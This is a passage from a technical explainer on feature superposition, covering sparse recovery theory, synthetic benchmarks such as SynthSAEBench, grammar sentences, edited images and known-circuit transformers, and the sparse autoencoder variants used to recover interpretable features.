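The guarantee above covers the worst-case input, and an ordinary one may be much easier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has convenient sizes for a test case, with 16,384 features, 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active at once. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the directions are random, exactly 34 features are active, and each has strength 1, although the strengths vary in the benchmark.

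When each feature is read using its own direction, every active feature adds its overlap with an inactive feature to that inactive feature's reading. These overlaps average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, which is almost as small as the Welch bound allows. But with 34 active features, the sum of the overlaps has a standard deviation of √(34/768) = 0.21, about six times the bound.

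A natural rule reports a feature as active if its reading exceeds 0.5. That threshold is about 2.4 standard deviations above zero for an inactive feature, whose reading exceeds it 0.9% of the time. Since 16,350 features are inactive, the rule produces roughly 140 false alarms, compared with 34 features that are active. It almost never misses an active feature, but four of every five features it reports are inactive. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false alarms to about three but misses about four of the active features.

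R² depends heavily on the threshold. If the readout outputs 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, its R² over all features together is about −3.2 at a threshold of 0.5, far worse than always guessing the average, and about 0.8 at a threshold of 0.75. A readout without a threshold does badly whatever probes it uses. For independent features with equal variance, a result in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that the best linear readout explains on average at most m/d of the variance, which is 4.7% here and 50% for an antipodal pair.

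The threshold of 0.75 works this well only because every active feature has the same strength. A feature active at 0.3 would be indistinguishable from the interference, and any threshold low enough to detect it would produce more than a thousand false positives.

How much wider would the layer have to be? Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a formula for random directions. For any one set of k active features, the interference stays below ε on every reading, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

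m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

In the example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 4,100 dimensions. The formula is conservative, since the bell-curve estimate above gives one false alarm per input at about 2,000 dimensions. The required width now grows with k rather than k² because interference from random directions mostly cancels, whereas the worst-case proof allows for an input on which it all adds up.

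However, the guarantee covers only typical combinations of features. If the readout fails on a combination for a given set of directions, it will fail every time that combination occurs. Some combinations recur very often in text, so even one that fails could cause many errors.

### Using what the first reading found

A second pass can make a readout much more accurate in the original 768 dimensions. Suppose the first pass, with a threshold of 0.75, reports 33 features, of which 30 are active. The readout subtracts the directions of all 33 from the activation, which leaves four missed features and three false ones with their signs reversed. It then reads every feature from this remainder and adds the result to the feature's first estimate, which is 1 if the feature was reported and 0 if not. Only seven directions still interfere, so the standard deviation of the interference drops to about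 √(7/768), or 0.095. A threshold of 0.5 is then more than five standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so the second pass will usually make no mistakes.

This estimate treats the seven directions as freshly drawn at random, which is only roughly true, but it shows why the method works. The readout is no longer linear, because what it subtracts depends on which features it has already found. Iterative hard thresholding, one of several standard algorithms Vompa discusses, works similarly. It repeatedly uses the remainder to correct its estimates and keeps the k largest.

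Basis pursuit, the best-studied method of this family, finds all the values together rather than in passes. In the example, an activation gives 768 equations for 16,384 unknown values, so infinitely many lists of values would produce it. Basis pursuit chooses the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which tends to have few nonzero values. According to Garg and colleagues, classical work by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho implies that a width of the order of k log(d/k) is enough for basis pursuit to exactly recover every list with at most k nonzero values.

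The logarithm comes from the number of possible combinations. There are about 2³⁴⁸ ways to choose 34 features out of 16,384, so identifying the active ones takes about 348 bits, which grows roughly in proportion to k log(d/k). Deriving a minimum width from this bit count also requires an assumption about precision or noise because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a single number with unlimited precision could store any amount of information.

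### What sparse recovery requires

The guarantee for basis pursuit depends on the feature directions. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) uses a condition called restricted isometry, which requires any weighted sum of a small set of directions to have nearly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. For any set of S directions, the squared length may differ from its value in the perpendicular case by at most a fraction δ_S. Basis pursuit recovers any k active features if δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2.

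The condition involves more than k directions because the readout has to distinguish between two lists of values. If each list has k nonzero entries, their difference can have up to 2k. The two lists produce the same activation if the feature directions, weighted by that difference, add up to zero. This can happen even when the directions are widely spaced, as in the triangle example when all three features were equally active.

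Restricted isometry is hard to check for a given set of directions, but random directions satisfy it with overwhelming probability if the layer is wide enough for k. It also keeps the error in the recovered values to at most a constant times the size of the noise in the activation. The constant is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 1/5. This bound matters because neural network activations are at best approximately sums of sparse features.

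Earlier guarantees relied on pairwise overlaps alone and were much weaker. Candes and colleagues cite one by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, which covers up to (1/M + 1)/4 active features if no overlap exceeds M. Even if the 16,384 directions reached the Welch bound, the guarantee would cover only seven active features. A readout may still recover more than seven, because this limit applies only to what anyone can prove from pairwise overlaps.

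The results so far need very different widths, as the example shows:

| Readout | Requirement | Width that is enough | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every reading within 0.5, for every set of k active features | 4k² ln(d)/ε² | 180,000 |
| One linear map, random directions | Every reading within 0.5, with 99% probability for any one set of k active features | (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) | 4,100 |
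| Basis pursuit, random directions | Exact values, for every set of k active features | C × k ln(d/k) | 210 × C |

The 180,000 dimensions are more than ten times the number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would take far fewer. The matching lower bound does not cover the example either, because it holds only if ε is larger than √5 × k^1.5/√d, which is about 3.5 here, more than three times the strength of an active feature. Both bounds in the k² result describe layers with far more features than dimensions and very few active features.

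The last row is also not directly comparable with the width of 768, because the formula leaves the constant C unspecified. The guarantee covers the example only if C is below about 3.7. The estimate for reading twice suggests that 768 dimensions are enough for typical inputs, but it doesn't guarantee this for every input.

The k² and k log(d/k) results are compatible, even though both cover every set of k active features. A linear map applies the same weights to every activation, so those weights must work despite interference from any k features at once. Basis pursuit solves a new problem for each activation, so it can attribute interference to the features that caused it. This takes more computation, usually many steps, while a network layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity in one step. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder also works in one step, so Vompa counts it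 among the linear readouts.

### Finding unknown directions

All these readouts require known feature directions. In a trained network, a researcher has only activations and has to estimate the directions too. In the example, that adds 16,384 × 768, or about 12.6 million, unknown numbers. No single activation can determine them, so the researcher has to combine evidence from many inputs.

Without further assumptions, no amount of activation data is enough to recover the features. We can replace any set of features with mixtures of themselves and change their directions to undo the mixing, and the activations stay exactly the same. We can use sparsity to tell the two versions apart. A mixture of several features is usually active whenever any one of them is, so the mixed version needs more active features per input.

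Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state conditions under which only one description is possible:

- The activation is exactly a sum of feature directions, with at most k features active on any input and no negative values.
- No combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling out. This is the lower half of restricted isometry.
- Every set of k features occurs together on some inputs, with enough variety in the values that they do not follow a few fixed linear relations.

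If a rival description also meets the condition on directions and has the same number of features and the same k, it is the same description with the features in a different order. No such rival can be exact with a smaller k, and one with fewer features in total must use at least 2k of them on some input.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the last point with a vocabulary example. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one.

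The third condition is by far the least realistic. In the example, all of the about 10¹⁰⁵ combinations would have to occur, and no collection of text could contain that many. But some condition of this kind is necessary. If French and positive sentiment always occur together in the same proportion, the activations contain only the sum of the two directions. No method could separate the two directions using those activations, though anyone who already knew both directions could read both values.

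A second theorem by Peng and colleagues uses weaker assumptions. It assumes that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. If a dictionary is too small for all the features, but its reconstruction error is close to the best possible for its size and it uses a suitable number of active features per input, then it approximately recovers the most common features. Peng and colleagues also extend the result to hierarchies, in which a specific feature never occurs without a more general one.

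Whether training finds such a dictionary is a separate problem. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Cui and colleagues, who calculated the best possible solutions for sparse autoencoders in certain settings. Even these solutions matched the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

### Storing features and computing with them

Besides preserving feature values, a network computes new features from old ones, such as a feature that is active only when a text is both French and in the past tense. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing features takes far more width than storing them. When only a few features are active at once, a layer with n neurons can store exponentially many features, but for the tasks studied, it can compute only on the order of n²/log n.

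Their argument is based on counting the bits in the weights. One of their tasks is to permute features, so that an input with feature 1 active produces an output with, say, feature 7 active. There are d! ways to permute d features. For one architecture to perform any of these permutations by changing only its weights, it needs a different weight setting for each, which takes about d log₂ d bits. A network with a fixed number of layers has on the order of m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must grow at least as fast as √(d log d).

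With 768 dimensions, a single weight matrix has 589,824 entries. At one bit per entry, the matrix can specify any permutation of up to about 42,000 features. At eight bits per entry, the limit is about 280,000. The packing formula gives 32 million directions in the same 768 dimensions, even with overlaps limited to 0.3.

The limit holds even if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed share of a specified set of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. But it applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family, with its outputs in a prescribed order. A single task can need a much smaller network. For example, the permutation that leaves the activation unchanged needs no weights. Hänni and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, constructed a layer that computes an AND for every pair of d features with a width of about √d, up to logarithmic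 factors. This is well below Adler and Shavit's limit for that number of outputs, but it doesn't contradict the limit, because the task is fixed and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to combine.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their own limit. One version assigns each AND of two features a random subset of the neurons and sends both inputs there. Each of those neurons subtracts 1 from the sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, so it stays on only if both features are active. The subsets for different ANDs overlap, which produces interference. Averaging over each subset weakens the interference, and a threshold then removes it. Computing d′ ANDs exactly this way takes a width of about √d′ × log d′.

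This holds for at most two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the required network size by a factor on the order of v × 2^v × log d, and for v = 34, v × 2^v alone is nearly 600 billion. The design is therefore impractical for a layer like the one in the example, but trained networks may still use the idea behind it. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found that small networks trained in the ordinary way also route inputs to shared groups of neurons.

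## How synthetic attribute datasets are built

Researchers have three main ways to build test data with known answers. They can choose feature directions and values and add them up into activations, without running a network. They can write sentences or edit images so that they know the attributes of every input, and run a trained model on those inputs. Or they can train a small model to carry out a computation they specified.

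| Dataset | What the experimenter knows | What the experimenter does not know | Superposition by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | Every feature's direction, and its value on every input | Nothing about the data | Yes |
| Generated text | The attribute labels of each sentence | The model's directions and its other features | No |
| Edited images | Which attribute differs between two images | The model's directions and its other features | No |
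| Models with known circuits | The steps of the computation and which component does each | The directions inside each component | No |

Only synthetic activations let the experimenter set both the number of features and the number of dimensions they share. A language model processing generated sentences may well store tense and sentiment in superposition, but the experimenter cannot set the overlap or look it up. Elhage and colleagues had partial control in their small networks. They chose the feature values, and training determined the directions, which anyone could then read from the weights.

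### Activations without a network

A traditional way to make synthetic activations is to turn each feature on independently with a fixed probability, draw its strength from a bell curve, and add up the directions of the active features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar simple dataset, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active features. If every active feature had strength 1, the interference on a reading would have a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.21 in the earlier example of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

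Features in real data are not independent, and some researchers have tried to reproduce this in synthetic datasets. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) followed a 2022 design by Sharkey and colleagues, placing 512 features in 256 dimensions and dividing them into 12 groups. The generator picks a group and then three features from it, so features in the same group tend to be active together. (The paper gives a total of 36 active features per input, which fits three from every group rather than three from one.) Within a group, each feature is 0.99 times as likely to be picked as the one before it. With about 43 features in a group, the most common is only about one and a half times as frequent as the rarest, so the dataset has no truly rare features.

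Results are hard to compare when each paper builds its own generator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to solve this problem. It includes both a generator with adjustable settings and a fixed configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, on which everyone can test the same methods.

### The SynthSAEBench generator

The generator first draws 16,384 random feature directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, then adjusts them for 100 steps to reduce the sum of their squared overlaps. Afterward, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature is about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even the best possible placement would barely lower this figure. They also estimate that a billion features in a language model with about 2,000 dimensions would overlap by a similar amount, so they consider 768 dimensions a reasonable choice.

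Each feature then gets a probability of being active. The probabilities follow Zipf's law, so they fall as a power of the feature's rank, roughly as word frequencies do in a language. The exponent is 0.5, and the probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

For each input, the generator draws a number for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which the generator sets to match the feature's intended probability of being active. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature with probability 0.4, 1.64 for one with probability 0.05, and 3.29 for one with probability 0.0005.

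This detour through a bell curve makes it easy to correlate features without changing how often each one is active. For each input, the generator draws 25 shared random numbers, ε₁ to ε₂₅, and one private random number ηᵢ for each feature. Feature i's number is

gᵢ = Fᵢ₁ε₁ + … + Fᵢ,₂₅ε₂₅ + √δᵢ × ηᵢ

where the weights Fᵢⱼ stay the same for all inputs, and δᵢ is 1 minus the sum of the feature's squared weights. That choice of δᵢ keeps the variance of gᵢ at 1, so the thresholds remain correct. Two features with similar weights tend to exceed their thresholds on the same inputs, and two with opposite weights tend to avoid each other. The method needs only 25 weights per feature, whereas a full table of correlations would have about 134 million different pairs.

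In the standard configuration, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between two features' bell-curve numbers is typically weak, about 0.05 in either direction (√25 × 0.1²). Most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy.

Before applying the hierarchy, the generator draws a strength for each active feature from that feature's own bell curve and sets any negative value to zero. The average strength falls from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and the spread varies by feature.

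The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each root has four children, each child has four children, and so on for three levels below the root. One tree therefore contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, and all the trees together contain 10,880. The other 5,504 features stand alone. Three rules apply within a tree, in this order:

1. A child is off whenever its parent is off. "Golden retriever" cannot be active without "dog".
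2. At most one child of the same parent can be active. If several are on, the generator picks one at random and turns the others off.
3. The generator multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength, divided by the parent's average strength. A strongly active "dog" makes "golden retriever" stronger too.

The first two rules make children active less often than their target probabilities, so the generator compensates by turning them on more often at the start. It initially turns on each child with probability (p/P)(1 + S/P), where p is the child's target probability, P is its parent's probability, and S is the sum of its siblings' probabilities.

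This correction cannot always succeed. Only one child can be active at a time, so the children's frequencies cannot add up to more than the parent's. Suppose the 128 roots are the most common features and the probabilities are a linear rescaling of the power law. The assigned probabilities then add up to about 59 active features per input, about 8 of them roots. Each lower level of the trees can add at most another 8, and the features outside the trees add between 4 and 5, so the total cannot exceed about 37. This agrees well with the L0 of 34 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report, and it suggests that many lower-level features are active less often than their assigned probabilities.

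Finally, the generator multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results, and adds a constant vector of length 0.5. The activations have an average length of 28, which matches one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This is roughly the expected length, since 34 nearly perpendicular vectors of length 4.7 add up to one of length about √34 × 4.7, or 27.

### One activation by hand

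A small example with four features in three dimensions shows the steps together. "Animal" is the parent of "dog" and "bird", and "French" has no parent or children. The target probabilities are 0.4 for animal, 0.1 for dog, 0.1 for bird and 0.05 for French. After compensation, the generator turns dog on with probability 0.1/0.4 × (1 + 0.1/0.4) = 0.31, and bird with the same probability.

| Feature | Probability used | Threshold | Number drawn | Strength drawn | Final strength |
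|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Bird | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 0 |
| French | 0.05 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

All four numbers exceed their thresholds, so all four features start out active. Dog and bird exclude each other, and in this case the random choice removes bird. Animal has a strength of 6.0 against an average of 5.0, so dog's strength rises by a factor of 1.2, to 4.8.

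Suppose that the directions are (1, 0, 0) for animal, (0, 1, 0) for dog, (0, 0, 1) for bird and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for French, and that the constant vector is (0, 0.3, 0.4). The activation is

6.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 4.8 × (0, 1, 0) + 4.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + (0, 0.3, 0.4) = (8.4, 5.1, 3.6)

Subtracting the constant vector and taking the dot product with bird's direction gives 3.2. Bird is off, and the reading comes entirely from French, whose direction overlaps bird's by 0.8. The experimenter has the list of true strengths, so they can count this reading as a false alarm.

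### What the generator leaves out

A standard test trains a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using fewer latents than features, because they expect any autoencoder trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 that are active on an average input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, other researchers used the benchmark to check whether popular quality scores for autoencoders agree with the true answers.

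Researchers can change any setting, which helps them find out why a method fails. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports experiments with the third hierarchy rule switched off and with widths between 256 and 1,536 dimensions. Scores on modified versions are not directly comparable with scores on the standard version.

Everything about the dataset is known, but its features have no meaning. "Dog" and "French" in the example are only names for rows in a table. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word counts, related words had similar directions, but here a child's direction is no closer to its parent's than to any other feature's. Every activation is also an exact sum of feature directions, with no noise or unexplained remainder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know the right number of features,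 correlations or hierarchy depth, since nobody knows these for a language model.

In other generators, a feature can span more than one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses 48 geometric shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in place of single directions. To make an activation, the generator selects a few shapes, takes a point on each, places each point in its shape's own randomly chosen subspace, and sums the points with some noise. For a circle, a method has to recover the plane in which the circle lies, because there is no single true direction to compare with a latent.

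Synthetic activations also produce no model output to steer, so experimenters can only check whether a steering vector points in the right direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* includes a test of this kind. Its generator has one target feature and many background features, a random few of which are active on each input. The generator draws the target's strength from one distribution for positive examples and another for negative ones. The experimenters estimate the target's direction from the difference between the average activations of the two groups, as in the earlier French example, and compare it with the true direction. Testing whether a vector changes what a model does still requires a model and inputs with known attributes.

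### Sentences from a grammar

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated such inputs as English sentences. Each sentence has labels for four attributes:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

The sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with phrases. When several rules apply, one is chosen at random. Each symbol is marked with the attributes its phrase must express. A symbol for a passive sentence in the past tense becomes a template such as "object was verb by subject". A subject symbol marked "news" and "positive" can then become "the successful team", and one marked "fantasy" and "negative" can become "the evil sorcerer". Because the rules contain the attributes, no one has to label the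 sentences by hand.

| Sentence | Voice | Tense | Domain | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." | Active | Present | Science | Positive |
| "The event was explained in the recent report." | Passive | Past | News | Neutral |

The dataset has 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The four attributes have 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations, so an even split would give each combination about 8,000 training sentences and 21 test sentences.

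The dataset is mainly designed to control how strongly attributes correlate. Mueller and colleagues pick two attribute values, such as positive sentiment and science, and introduce an unlabeled common cause that makes both more likely. Neither attribute affects the other. This imitates confounding in real collections, where, for example, scientific text might be mostly cheerful because much of it comes from press releases.

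In practice, they create the correlation by selecting sentences from the full set. Positive sentiment normally occurs in a third of the sentences and science in a quarter, so a twelfth of all sentences have both. For a correlation of ρ, the share with both has to rise to

1/12 + ρ × √(1/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/4) = 0.083 + 0.204ρ

At ρ = 0.5, 18.5% of all sentences are both positive and about science, so about three-quarters of the science sentences are positive. At ρ = 0.9, the share would be 26.7%, which is impossible if only 25% of sentences are about science. With these frequencies, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.82. Mueller and colleagues test correlations of up to 1, which requires changing how often the attributes occur as well as how often they occur together. At the strongest settings, either change could therefore affect a method's score.

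Only the sparse autoencoder, or other method under test, is trained on the correlated sentences. The language model that produces the activations stays fixed, so any association it has between science and cheerfulness comes from its original training. The experiment therefore shows how correlated data affects the search for features, not how it affects the features a language model learns.

Before relying on the labels, Mueller and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to check that these language models represent the attributes in a readable form. Each probe detected its own attribute with high accuracy and did no better than chance on the others. These results make it reasonable to look for the attributes in those models, but they do not identify one correct direction for each attribute.

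The grammar also simplifies language greatly. A positive sentence tends to be positive throughout, with a "brilliant" scientist, "remarkable" findings and the verb "celebrates". Some phrases indicate two attributes at once, as "the evil sorcerer" does with domain and sentiment. A latent that responds to this phrase may be faithful to the model and still look like a mixture of the two attributes when compared with the labels. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their text is much narrower than what researchers usually train autoencoders on, and that four categorical attributes are few. Larger benchmarks such as AxBench cover many more concepts but test them one at a time, without measuring whether steering one changes another.

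### Pairs of edited images

A latent may respond to something that usually accompanies the labelled attribute rather than to the attribute itself. For example, a latent that seems to detect boats may detect water. Labels alone cannot rule this out. A direct test is to change one attribute, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and check whether the latent responds. Such a change is fairly easy to make in generated text and much harder in photographs.

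Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used an image-editing model to build two datasets. The first, synCUB, starts with bird photographs that people have labelled for 312 attributes. For each edit, the model receives one photograph to change and another that shows the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. Its instructions are to change only that attribute and preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. For the second dataset, synCOCO, the model removes every instance of one type of object from an everyday scene. Klotz and colleagues did not add objects, because a car inserted into a dining room would look unrealistic.

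Image-editing models make mistakes, so both datasets needed checking:

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Type of edit | Replaces one attribute of a bird | Removes one type of object |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or object types covered | 43 | 79 |
| Who checked the pairs kept | People checked only pairs that a classifier flagged | People checked every pair |

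The labels in synCUB are less certain than those from a grammar. A classifier flagged 54% of the pairs as doubtful, and people reviewed these and removed 130, or about 8% of the flagged pairs. Klotz and colleagues later mixed 150 flagged pairs with 150 unflagged ones and reviewed them without knowing which were which. They rejected 21% of the flagged pairs and 11% of the unflagged ones, and concluded that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty. But this review was much stricter on flagged pairs than the first, so some of the remaining flagged pairs are probably faulty too.

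The test has two stages. The first uses the original photographs to match latents with attributes. For each attribute, it searches for up to three latents whose combined activity best reproduces the human labels. It allows several latents because an autoencoder may split an attribute such as "striped belly" between one latent for stripes and another for bellies.

The second stage uses the edited pairs. For example, an edit might change a bird's belly from solid to striped. The response for the added attribute, "striped", is +1 if its matched latents go from all off to at least one on, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if nothing changes. The response for the removed attribute, "solid", follows the same rule and should be −1. TAPAScore is the average response for added attributes minus the average response for removed ones. Its maximum is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where the edits only remove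 attributes.

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activations from two vision models. They first checked that their scores were higher for trained autoencoders than for useless ones. TAPAScore fell almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and the matching score also dropped clearly. Three scores from earlier research failed this check on at least one of the two datasets, and one of them was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

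Adding latents often improved the match with the labels but worsened the response to edits. The TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on each input, showed this most clearly. On the bird images, its matching score rose until it had 2,048 latents, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four types did worse on edits at the largest sizes. The fourth, the Matryoshka autoencoder, improved up to 2,048 latents, although its scores were lower overall. Across all the bird experiments, autoencoders with better matching scores tended to respond better to edits. On the everyday scenes, this relationship disappeared, or reversed when the matching allowed only one latent per attribute.

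Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries for this reason. A likely explanation is that a larger set of latents offers more chances to find a few whose activity happens to fit the labels. Even untrained autoencoders got higher matching scores as they grew, and Klotz and colleagues subtract this baseline when comparing sizes.

An edited image may differ from the original in more than the intended attribute, because the original is a photograph and the edited image comes from an image generator. The classifiers used to check the edits were noticeably less accurate on the generated images, which suggests that the difference is more than superficial. But latents matched to attributes that the edit left unchanged mostly stayed stable, so the scores do not just reflect a general reaction to generated images. The test also shows only that a latent responds to a change in the input.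 Klotz and colleagues leave it to future work to change the latents and see how a model's output changes.

### Transformers with known circuits

The remaining approach controls the model instead of its inputs. A circuit is a path through a network that carries out an identifiable computation. If experimenters know the circuit, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. Lindner and colleagues developed Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Experimenters then know the circuit with certainty, but the weights are very different from those that ordinary training produces. Each neuron also represents only one feature, so these models are little help in testing methods for separating mixed features.

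Geiger and colleagues found a way to train a chosen circuit into a network. Suppose a program adds three numbers by first computing s = a + b and then s + c. On the input (2, 1, 4), s is 3 and the result is 7. On the input (5, 5, 1), s is 10. If we run the program on the first input but replace s with its value from the second, the result is 14. The training procedure makes the same swap in the network, copying the activation of the component that should hold s from the second run into the first, and penalises the network if its output is not 14. After enough training, that component has to hold s.

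A network could pass this test while still using components that have no role in the program. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of those components during training and penalized any change in the output. They used this method to build InterpBench, a set of small transformers that have known circuits and weights similar to those of ordinarily trained models.

Evan, a researcher in the MATS training programme, extended the method in the forum post *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, with the aim of producing polysemantic neurons. The idea was to train several circuits into one transformer and make them share a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, the part of a transformer layer that contains its neurons. There were four simple tasks:

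- deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced
- deciding whether it has more left than right parentheses
- deleting letters that repeat the one just before them
- deleting letters that appeared anywhere earlier in the string

Each input to a combined model begins with a number that identifies the task. Evan also changed the penalty for unused components. Earlier training swapped one unused component at a time, which might let two of them act as backups for each other. Now each has a 50% chance of being swapped at every step, so the network cannot depend on a backup.

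Evan did not have time to check whether these models contain polysemantic neurons, and did not train any sparse autoencoders on them. The circuits share an MLP, but each could use a separate group of neurons. Polysemantic neurons alone would not prove superposition. Evan could have forced the circuits onto the same few neurons, but wanted any mixing to arise from training, as it does in real models.

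The method also controls which component holds a value, but not the direction it is stored in. An experimenter who trains a sparse autoencoder on the shared MLP knows which quantities should appear there, such as the running count of open parentheses, but has no list of true directions to compare with the latents. Evan points out that if the autoencoder fails to find the count, the autoencoder may be at fault, or the training may not have produced the intended circuit.

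## Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for feature directions using nothing but a collection of activations. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of latent values, most of them zero. The decoder has one direction for each latent, and it rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its value. For an activation h,

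z = σ(W_enc(h − c) + b)

ĥ = W_dec z + c

Here z is the list of latent values and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Each row of W_enc is one latent's probe, and each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, usually of length 1. The constants in b shift each latent's reading up or down, c is the part all activations share, and σ is a nonlinearity that sets most latents to zero. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and c to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

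The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compressed many known features into an activation with fewer dimensions. A sparse autoencoder does the reverse, expanding an activation into a longer list of features. Researchers hope the columns of W_dec will match the true feature directions, but the loss has no term that rewards this.

The three features in the triangle from earlier have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned all three exactly, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and applies a ReLU. When only one feature is active, the readings are exact, as before, and so is the rebuilt activation.

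If the first feature is active at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the encoder's raw readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the first latent is active, so the decoder returns (1.5, 0). The autoencoder misses the second feature and loses a quarter of the activation's squared length, even though all its directions are correct. The encoder computes every latent in a single step, so it cannot correct for interference.

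### Keeping most latents off

Without a limit on how many latents are active at once, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any features. For example, an autoencoder with 200 latents could rebuild any activation in 100 dimensions by giving each dimension one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. Researchers have several ways to make the autoencoder use fewer latents at once.

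The original method adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the latent values. Basis pursuit minimises the same sum. The penalty turns weak latents off, but it also shrinks the ones that stay on. If a single latent with value z reconstructs a feature of strength t, the loss (t − z)² + λz is lowest at z = t − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 is reconstructed as 1.8.

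TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest pre-activations on each input, so it needs no sparsity penalty and does not shrink the values it keeps. But it sets the same limit on active latents for every input, although some inputs contain more features than others.

BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a target average of 20 latents per input, it keeps the 20,000 largest readings in the batch. One input may then use 12 latents and another 30. Whether a latent stays on for one input therefore depends partly on the other inputs in the batch.

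JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. An ordinary ReLU with a negative bias also removes weak values, but it subtracts the same amount from strong ones. The loss penalises the number of active latents. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

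All of these methods can leave some latents dead, meaning they never activate. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which up to 90% of latents died without measures to prevent it. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

### Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several autoencoders nested like Russian dolls. With 3,200 latents, for example, it might reconstruct each activation three times, using the first 1,600 latents, the first 2,560, and all 3,200. Training minimises the sum of the three reconstruction losses. The first 1,600 latents affect every loss, which encourages the autoencoder to use them for common, general features. Bussmann and colleagues designed this partly to prevent absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more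 specific latent activates instead.

A Matching Pursuit autoencoder uses its decoder directions to encode activations, without an encoder matrix. It finds the direction with the largest dot product with the activation, adds that dot product to the corresponding latent's value, subtracts the latent's contribution from the activation, and repeats on what remains. On the activation (1.5, 0.87) from the triangle, it first picks latent 1 at 1.5, which leaves (0, 0.87), and then latent 2 at 0.75. The second step reduces the squared error from 0.75 to 0.19, and both active features have been found at three-quarters of their true strengths. Further steps would return to the same two latents and bring their values closer to 2 and 1. The drawback is that the steps have to run one after another.

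### Scores that use the true features

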